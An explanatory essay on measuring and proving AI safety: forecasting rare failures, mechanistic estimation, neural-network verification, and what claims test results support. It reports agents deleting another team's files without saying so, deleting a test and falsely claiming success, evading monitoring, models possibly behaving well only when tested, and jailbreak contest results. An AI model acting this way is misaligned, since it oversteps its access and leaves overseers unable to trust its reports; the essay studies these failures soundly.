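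For the misuse experiments, the researchers had a language model write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested four Claude models from 2024 or earlier. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the misuse settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the rescaled values of all the prompts instead of using only the highest values, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

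The forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the highest values observed. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing every such prompt, and the other prompts' elicitation probabilities would not reveal that any exist. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those tested. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they had no reference values beyond that.

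Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of all harmful answers took too much computation. Importance sampling can reduce the computation needed. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk on 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and used extreme-value theory to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results.

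### Calculating the rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to replace sampling with "mechanistic estimation", which deduces a network's average behavior from its structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Observing a catastrophe would take about 10^18 samples, but measuring the three rates separately takes only about three million.

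Multiplying the probabilities of the three conditions gives a valid estimate only if the conditions are independent, and sampling can't confirm that they are. Suppose the first condition holds for one input in a million, and in one out of every million of those cases a common cause makes the other two hold as well. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 10^−12, a million times the estimate of 10^−18, and discovering this by sampling would take about 10^12 inputs. The evidence for independence has to come from understanding how the network works.

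Another of ARC's examples shows how cautious a mechanistic estimator has to be. A function outputs 0 or 1 for each of the 2^*n* possible *n*-bit inputs, and a rough structural argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^*n*, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because it keeps its original guess of 0 for every input it hasn't checked. It may return 1 only if it has an explanation of why the function always outputs 1.

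This resembles the case of the 32 equally likely pass/fail patterns, in which each test settled one input and gave no information about the rest. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that an estimator can be this strict and still be accurate. The conjecture is roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. The principle is not yet fully precise, because nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic".

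The aim for mechanistic estimators is only to match sampling, because some behavior has no structure to exploit. If a function's average depends on 1,024 effectively random cases and there is time to check only 512, a mechanistic estimator does little better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which should have a lot of structure.

### Random networks and trained ones

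So far, ARC's strongest results are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. Without running the network on any input, their algorithm calculates the averages and correlations of the activations layer by layer, starting from the known distribution of the inputs. At each layer, it also calculates higher-order statistics called cumulants, which describe departures from a bell curve.

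They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, sampling needs more computation than the algorithm by a factor proportional to the number of units per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

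The algorithm's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often a unit would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm had a typical error under 30% for probabilities near two in a million, which is about 100 times too low to expect even one such event in a sample of that size. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too low. In networks with eight hidden layers, however, its most detailed version estimated average outputs less accurately than sampling did.

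ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the remaining step, extending it to trained networks, will be much harder. The algorithm tracks the statistics that matter most when the weights are random, but training can make other statistics important. Its guarantee is also an average over random weights, so it doesn't cover weights that somebody chose, like the extra ones in *g*.

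ARC plans to watch a network during training and record its structure as it forms. In a personal overview from June 2026, one of ARC's researchers admits that they do not fully understand any non-trivial example of this. There is also no formula for the distribution of questions people will ask a chatbot, so the researcher would learn it from samples. They argue that training may have shaped the network's weights to fool testers, but that nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. That seems reasonable for ordinary users, but it does not cover an opponent who chooses inputs to cause failures.

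### From a tiny failure rate to worst-case behavior

Suppose one of these methods accurately estimated the stop-sign classifier's failure rate at 10^−12. The chance of any failure in a billion pictures would be about one in 1,000. That rate is far lower than 10,000 clean tests can establish, but any rate above zero makes the universal claim false.

An estimate of zero would not prove the claim either, because importance sampling returns zero whenever none of the sampled inputs fails. The hidden picture that makes *g* fail may have a probability near 10^−2,466, far below the error of any estimate, so ruling it out takes a sound proof.

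A very low failure rate in testing can still bound the failure rate in deployment when the input distribution changes. By the density-ratio rule, if no input is more than a million times as likely in deployment as in testing, a test failure rate of 10^−12 guarantees a deployment failure rate of at most 10^−6.

Wu and Hilton suggest using estimates of very rare failures to guard against models that behave well only when they think they are being tested. A developer would choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. The wider the distribution, the lower the estimate has to be. If some inputs are 10^15 times as likely in deployment as in this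 distribution, even an estimated rate of 10^−12 puts no useful limit on the rate of catastrophes in deployment.

Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, since it requires examples of failures. A mechanistic estimate could reveal a possible failure before anyone has seen one, so training could make it less likely. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tried this kind of training by teaching a small network to imitate a random one. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

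Training a network to lower its estimated failure rate favors weights that make failures rare, but also weights that make the estimate too low. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when networks are trained against it, and ARC does not yet have one for trained networks.

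## Can a proof about the network cover the inputs that tests miss?

A sound proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it works with whole ranges of them at once. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how. It takes a number *x* between −10 and 10 and computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose a developer wants to prove that the output always lies between 0 and 1. *Interval arithmetic* passes a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of a single number. When *x* runs from −10 to 10, ReLU(x) runs from 0 to 10. *x* − 1 runs from −11 to 9, so ReLU(x − 1) runs from 0 to 9. Subtracting the second range from the first shows that the output is at least 0 − 9 = −9 and at most 10 − 0 = 10.

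These limits hold for every *x* in the range, so the method is sound, but they are very loose. The output could reach 10 only if *x* were 10 in one unit and 1 or less in the other. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two units' inputs as unrelated. It proves that *f* never exceeds 12, but it can't determine whether *f* ever exceeds 2.

Splitting the range at 0 and 1 gives the exact answer:

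- From −10 to 0, both units output 0, so f(x) = 0.
- From 0 to 1, only ReLU(x) is positive, so f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- From 1 to 10, both are positive, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

These cases cover every number from −10 to 10, so *f* stays between 0 and 1 throughout that range. The proof works because no unit switches on or off inside a piece, so the formula there is linear and *x* can cancel. Interval arithmetic alone would still give bounds of −8 and 10 on the last piece.

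Current tools mostly use something in between, bounding each unit by straight lines. For inputs from −10 to 10, ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (x + 10)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. ReLU(x − 1) lies on or above the line α(x − 1), for any slope α from 0 to 1. Together these give

f(x) ≤ (x + 10)/2 − α(x − 1).

With α = 1/2, *x* cancels and the upper limit is 5.5, compared with 10 from intervals. With these better bounds, the proof needs only one split, at 0, which leaves two cases instead of three. Below 0, the output is 0. Above 0, ReLU(x) is *x*, and setting α = 1 gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. A similar line above ReLU(x − 1) shows that f(x) is at least 0.1x, which isn't negative.

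### What splitting costs

Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of combinations, so 300 such units have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these never occur. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) can't be positive while ReLU(x) is zero. How many occur depends heavily on the number of inputs. A single layer of 50 units divides the range of one input, such as the heater's temperature, into at most 51 pieces. With five inputs, the maximum is about 2.4 million pieces, and with 50 or more it is 2^50, or about 10^15.

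A verification method is *complete* if it always settles the question given enough time. Splitting until no unit can switch is complete, but methods that only calculate bounds are incomplete. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that incomplete methods scale better but can raise false alarms. Interval arithmetic raises one when it allows *f* to reach 10.

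Researchers often combine fast incomplete tools with slower solvers. The designers of the original Safety Nets ran an incomplete tool on every box of inputs and, according to Christensen and colleagues, used slower solvers only on the boxes it left undecided. One of those solvers was Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). It combines a description of the network with the conditions for a failure into one system of constraints, so any solution is a counterexample.

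A network of this kind is linear apart from its ReLU units, and standard methods handle linear constraints easily. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that writing each ReLU unit as an either/or choice makes the search grow exponentially. Reluplex makes those choices only when it has to, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

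Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, the system that Christensen and colleagues tested in simplified form at every grid point. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe an encounter with another aircraft. They checked ten properties, one of which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Checking a property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

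### What current tools can prove

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. The ACAS Xu tasks now have a limit of 116 seconds each.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition ranked seven tools on 16 main sets of tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in 24 main sets, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tasks had changed, so the higher total doesn't measure how much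 the tool improved.

α,β-CROWN searches for the best slopes, like α in the example, and splits cases where the bounds are still too loose. A deliberately simple entry, which optimized the slopes but never split, proved only 544 properties. Part of that gap arose because it produced results for fewer sets of tasks.

| Set of tasks in 2026 | Tasks | Weights in the largest network | Inputs that one claim covers |
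|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements |
| Safety of control systems | 12 | 4,000 | Every state within limits, described by two to six numbers |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 4,000 | A box of 30-number codes around one sentence and its paraphrases |
| Small image transformers | 200 | 76,000 | Images very close to one photograph |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 1.8 million | Images close to one photograph |
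| VGG-16 image classifier | 18 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 values of one photograph |

In the sentence classifiers, a large language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer uses those numbers to classify the sentence. The proofs cover only the small network. They don't cover a paraphrase that the language model places outside the verified box, however similar its meaning is to the original.

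### Claims near one input and claims about all inputs

Most of these claims are *local*, meaning that they cover all inputs near a given one. Suppose a verifier proves that the stop-sign classifier gives one photograph the same label whenever each pixel's brightness changes by at most one level. Each pixel then has at most three possible values, so the proof covers up to 3^1,024, or about 10^489, pictures, which is more than anyone could test. But there are 10^2,466 possible pictures, so covering them all this way would take at least 10^1,977 proofs.

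The traffic-sign tasks are the closest real counterpart. Their designers picked three photographs for each of three networks and allowed five sizes of change to each photograph, making 45 tasks. Even if a tool proved all 45, the proofs would cover only those nine photographs and the images within the allowed changes.

Local claims are popular partly because the correct label for the photograph at the center of the region is already known. They are also easier to prove, since fewer units can switch within a small region. For *x* between 4.9 and 5.1, plain interval arithmetic puts f(x) between 0.8 and 1.2, a much narrower range than −9 to 10.

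A *global* claim covers the whole input space, and local robustness doesn't extend to it simply. Changing one pixel by one brightness level at a time can turn a picture of a stop sign into one of a speed-limit sign. A useful classifier has to change its label at some step, so it can't give every picture the same label as all its neighbors. A global robustness claim therefore has to make exceptions for pictures near where the label changes, and someone has to define which pictures those are.

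Global claims are more practical to prove for networks with few inputs and properties that are easy to write down. The control-system tasks require a network to satisfy its safety conditions in every state within the limits. Researchers can also reduce the number of inputs. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, they attached a second network that generates those images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the surroundings. A verifier can then check ranges of these four numbers instead of thousands of pixels, but the result applies only to images that the generator can produce. Any proof covers only the property and inputs it states.

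Even local proofs are hard to get for image classifiers. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with a method that makes proofs easier. One classified 83.54% of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For 66.04%, α,β-CROWN also proved that the network keeps the correct label under every change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each color value. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 6.58%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design classified only 57.19% correctly, and proofs succeeded for 35.49%.

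The 66.04% is a share of the photographs in a sample, so it is only a statistical estimate for new photographs. To get a guarantee for a new photograph, a developer has to run the verifier again, and has to know the correct label to tell whether the network is right.

### When a verifier is wrong

A sound method can still give wrong results if the program that implements it has a bug or its arithmetic differs from the network's. Tools in the competition lose 150 points for a wrong result and gain ten for a correct one. In 2026, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such result.

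Rounding makes it difficult even to say which results are wrong. In 2025, the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. For 2026, they specified the software that runs each counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts are now reproducible but still depend on that software. Many verifiers ignore rounding and analyze what Szász and colleagues call the theoretical network, which uses exact numbers, instead of the deployed one.

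One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. This doesn't prove the property, and its developer calls the method unsound. In 2025, under the strict rules, 55 of its results counted as wrong. When the organizers also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by at most one in a million, the number rose to 437. Many of the properties it had reported as true were therefore so close to false that a rounding error could change the answer.

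Researchers also test verifiers on a set of tasks whose networks have built-in counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding, much like the hidden picture in *g*. Every property in the 2025 version was false, so any tool that reported a proof almost certainly had a bug.

### Verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's input and output is *NP-complete*. If the output conditions describe a failure, such an input is a counterexample. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, since it takes only one run of the network. But an algorithm that always found out quickly whether one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

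One of those problems is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Suppose the formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", all of which must hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 otherwise. A network can subtract all such outputs from 1, so the result is 1 only if every clause holds. It also has to reject values between 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) does this, since it is 0 when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Asking whether the network can produce a 1 while all these expressions are 0 is the same as asking whether the formula can be true. The competition includes 100 networks that encode formulas in this general way, with known answers, to check that the verifiers work correctly.

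Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every such question in time polynomial in the size of the network and the property. A counterexample is always short, but if another widely believed conjecture is true, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any system whose proofs a computer can check quickly.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe one family, two-level lattice networks, for which fast algorithms exist. Difficulty can also depend on how a network is written. A program called Relusplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network with more units that can switch, without changing the function it computes. A developer therefore can't cite NP-completeness as a reason not to try to verify the stop-sign classifier.

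### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General verifiers don't require an understanding of what a network has learned to do. Someone who uses *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it carries out, might be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

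They trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible sequences, few enough to run them all. Each model has a single layer with one attention head, which forms a weighted average of information from the four positions. A number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1, and the model copies the number with the most weight.

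For each proof, people first show that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A computer then runs the calculation on a particular model. If the researchers have misunderstood the model, the guaranteed accuracy will be too low, but the model will still be at least that accurate. The statistical estimates of rare failures lack this safeguard.

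| How the proof works | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 models | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all 16,777,216 sequences | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | 0.9531 | 2^25 |
| Also assumes the worst about groups of small numbers | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| Also replaces two matrices with simpler approximations | 0.610 | 2^21 |

The proof that guarantees 0.9531 needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every sequence. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 8, it checks simpler sequences that keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 8, but fill the other places using at most one other number from the original. Examples are 12, 50, 12, 8 and 31, 50, 31, 8. The attention head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 31 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone. If the model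 is right on all the simpler sequences, it is therefore right on the original.

That guarantee still allows about 787,000 wrong answers, while the models make about 13,000 on average. The shorter proofs give weaker bounds because they consider parts of the model separately. If two quantities both depend on the largest number in the sequence and a proof finds the worst case of each, the proof may use 50 for that number in one place and 20 in the other. The same error occurred with *x* in interval arithmetic. Gross and colleagues reduced the problem by moving the part that depends on the shared number into one of the two quantities. Without this step, the bound of 0.702 falls to 0.349.

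Small approximation errors are a more serious obstacle. The model's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. Replacing the whole product with this pattern causes little error. But if a proof simplifies each matrix separately, it has to assume the errors combine in the worst possible way, and the resulting bound guarantees almost nothing. Ten thousand errors of 0.01 can add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but with random signs the total is usually around 1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors cancel.

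Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, proofs may be harder to find for larger models, which have many more layers. They suggest that future work could estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones. ARC, which funded the project, does this in its work on mechanistic estimation, but the results are not strict proofs.

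*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since applied a related idea to GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Earlier researchers had examined individual prompts and identified two attention heads that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each head keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers representing the words change slightly. They could certify this on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only 1.7% of them for the other.

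The changes they allowed are tiny. By their calibration, changes two to four times as large go only 3–7% of the way to the nearest prompt with one word replaced. Each certificate therefore covers only one actual prompt, even though it covers infinitely many lists of numbers. It also concerns only where a head attends, not whether the model's answer is safe.

Zhang and colleagues' results for several layers depend partly on sampling. They estimate the error of a linear approximation from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. They found no counterexamples in 450 checks, but the largest possible error may be greater than the largest error in a sample, so these results are not strict proofs. They also have a formula that gives a guaranteed limit on the error, but that limit is much looser.

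### Proving a checker instead of the network

Sometimes a developer can leave the network unproved and prove something about a small program that checks or corrects its output. The function *f* can serve as such a program, since it leaves numbers from 0 to 1 unchanged and moves all others to the nearer end of that range. If *y* is the heater network's output in kilowatts, the corrected output

10 · f(y/10)

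is always between 0 and 10. The proof by cases covers *y* from −100 to 100 and extends to all numbers, because nothing changes beyond those limits. The heater then never exceeds 10 kilowatts at any temperature, even if its network has a narrow bump at 20.05 degrees that no test has found. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the weights.

Safety Nets also put a simple component in front of an unproved network, but they need a list of the network's errors. The heater's limiter doesn't need one because it can detect an excessive output directly. The proof checker Lean also checks outputs directly. A language model may make mistakes in a long mathematical argument, but Lean accepts the argument only if every step follows, so users don't have to trust the model.

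Verifiers would benefit from this kind of protection too. The tool that came second in the 2026 competition settled 3,108 tasks without a recorded error, and its creators had the coding assistant Claude Code write it in two months. That record is still only a finite test of the tool. If a verifier also had to output each proof in full, a much smaller program could check the proof, and only that program would need to be correct. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

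A checker that can reject an output also needs a safe fallback. A heater can switch off, but an aircraft on a collision course has no equally simple option. The checker must recognize failures as well. For the stop-sign classifier, it would have to determine whether the picture shows a stop sign, which is the problem the network was trained to solve.

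## What may a developer claim about safety after testing?

Most developers release a network without any proof, so they have to decide what they can claim from their test results. Suppose a company is about to release the stop-sign classifier. Its testers drew 10,000 pictures at random from last year's recordings of one country's roads, checked every answer and found no failures. The company could make any of five claims, which need very different evidence.

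| Claim | Evidence it needs | What 10,000 clean tests support |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found in these tests | A complete record of the tests | All 10,000 pictures passed |
| Failure rate at most *p* on this distribution | Independent random draws, and testers who notice every failure | At most 0.03% on last year's roads, with 95% confidence |
| Failure rate at most *M* · *p* on any distribution where no input is more than *M* times as likely as in testing | The same, and a reason to believe that deployment stays within *M* | At most 0.3% if *M* is 10, with 95% confidence |
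| No failure in a stated region of the input space | A test of every input in the region, or a proof | Nothing about untested pictures |
| No failure on any input | The same for the whole input space | Nothing about untested pictures |

The claims get stronger down the table, though not in every respect, and only the last implies all the others. For example, a proof about every picture close to one of 500 photographs has no exceptions, but a car's camera may almost never record any of those pictures, so the proof puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

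"We tested the classifier on 10,000 pictures and it is safe" sounds like a claim about every input. The company's evidence supports a narrower claim: on pictures like last year's, this version fails at most about three times in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the company also has good reason to think that no picture will be more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, it can add that the failure rate in use is at most about 0.3%, with the same confidence. It can't add this if it expects people to search for failures, because there is then no useful limit *M* on how much more likely a picture can become.

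Even a finding of no failures depends on how thoroughly people looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there, so the July count was correct only as a count of the incidents found by then. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

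Automated checking can miss failures too. UK AISI uses a language model to detect cheating in its tests and compares the model's results with cases that people identified. It still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

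Two other benchmarks measure how often an attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chemical attacks that succeeded | Biological attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are estimates of a failure rate on a stated distribution. For cheating, the distribution is a random choice among 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate is 4.1%, and Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to fit a model to them.

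Gray Swan defines the cheating rate as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal describes the 0.8% as a share of scenarios, but that can't be right, since 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of a scenario. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would then see cheating in 20% of runs.

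The benchmark supports much weaker conclusions about tasks outside it. Repeated runs of one scenario have a lot in common, so the cautious sample size for new scenarios is the number of scenarios, 25, rather than the number of runs. By the formula behind the 3/*n* rule, a model that never cheated in any of the 25 could still cheat in as many as 11% of new scenarios, at 95% confidence. That bound holds only if the scenarios were drawn at random from the tasks people give to agents, and these weren't chosen that way.

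The same results show that no model in the table can be said to never cheat or to resist every attack. Each of the three cheated at least once, and at least one attack succeeded against each.

### What Anthropic means by "low"

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has weaker safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so only approved organizations can use it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic gave a "low" rating to the risk from misalignment, meaning that the model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

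This rating comes closest to the claim about deployment with a limit *M*, because it is about real use, but it replaces *M* with a judgment about how much real use differs from testing. It doesn't match any of the five claims, because it has no failure rate, distribution or confidence level, and because it concerns catastrophic harm, which depends on what people do after a failure as well as on how often the model fails.

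The judgment rests on an argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on earlier models, which makes eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. A separate claim covers "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in certain situations, here called a trigger set. Anthropic lists as one limitation of the argument that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

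Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Readers can tell that the estimated risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Mowshowitz complains that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", since Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, though he says the decisions are usually good. He asks what higher score would have changed the decision on the biology threshold. The same question is fair for the misalignment rating, because a developer who names the result that would change a rating gives outsiders something to check.

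Outsiders have so far had limited means of checking developers' safety claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August argument. The reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says the review's conclusions did not change before publication. Reviewers in that position can catch a bad inference, but they can't check whether the test records behind it are complete.

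### The argument for provable safety

Some researchers think that such evidence is too weak for powerful AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defend a broader family of methods. The core of their shared case has four premises:

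1. Tests limit failures only under the conditions that testers sampled.
2. Opponents, or AI systems more capable than people, will bring about conditions that nobody sampled.
3. A single failure under those conditions could be catastrophic.
4. Stronger guarantees are attainable.

The conclusion is that developers of such systems should have to provide the stronger guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a safety guarantee that allows a small, known probability of failure, provided that the figure doesn't rest on tests alone. They want every system to come with a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects, a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may prove that the system meets the specification on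 every input, give a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or give an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as computing power grows.

The premise about testing is hard to dispute when tests are the only evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three failures per million miles. They also point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars, which would make the result out of date.

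They expect stronger limits from adversarial testing, understanding a network's internals and better theories of how networks generalize. But they object that every such method still needs strong assumptions, for example that the inputs a network receives in use resemble those in testing.

### Do opponents reach the untested inputs?

OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around its safeguards within a day. In November 2026, Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to make AI models break their rules. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The most resistant of the 24 ranked models broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant in 11.4%.

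Reaching an untested input does no harm unless the system fails on it, and an attacker also needs access to the system. But 74% of the contest's participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 produced 157,308 breaks. A developer whose testers resemble the unsuccessful majority would find no failures and learn little about what the others could do.

The evidence about highly capable systems is less direct. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that using powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume the distribution will shift. They also worry that a system might recognize its tests and behave well only during them. Both are predictions, but a developer who relies on test results has to assume neither will matter much, and that assumption also needs evidence.

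### Failures that people can correct

Engineers routinely release products that sometimes fail, then repair or recall them. Suppose people use the classifier ten million times a day, its failure rate is 0.0003, and the company needs one day to notice a problem and withdraw the product. The classifier will fail about 3,000 times before the company withdraws it. If each failure makes a car brake late and the driver can step in, the company might be able to defend that risk. If one failure in 3,000 kills someone, the company should expect about one death before the withdrawal.

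For an irreversible failure, the relevant number is the probability that it happens at least once over the whole period of use. A small risk per use can therefore be unacceptable for a widely used system, and 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out such a risk.

Many failures of current agents are recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. About 79% involved either no real damage or a recoverable loss, another 17% took substantial effort to put right, and 121 (3.4%) involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the complaints, and a language model assigned the labels. The complaints don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the uses that went well.

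Monitoring real use can supply such a rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI lab Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of overstating success in about as many. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Measurements like these avoid much of the problem of unrealistic tests, but a developer can make them only after people have started using the system.

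This reply is a good answer to anyone who demands a proof for every AI product, but it doesn't answer Tegmark and Omohundro or Dalrymple and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with systems whose failures might be irreversible. Anthropic also makes this distinction in its risk report, where it argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

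Critics of provable safety mostly dispute that stronger guarantees are attainable. They say that a proof is about symbols and that a world model is never exactly right. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal faults, but this could not show that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. The critics add that nobody has ever had a full proof of good behavior for an engineered system in the physical world.

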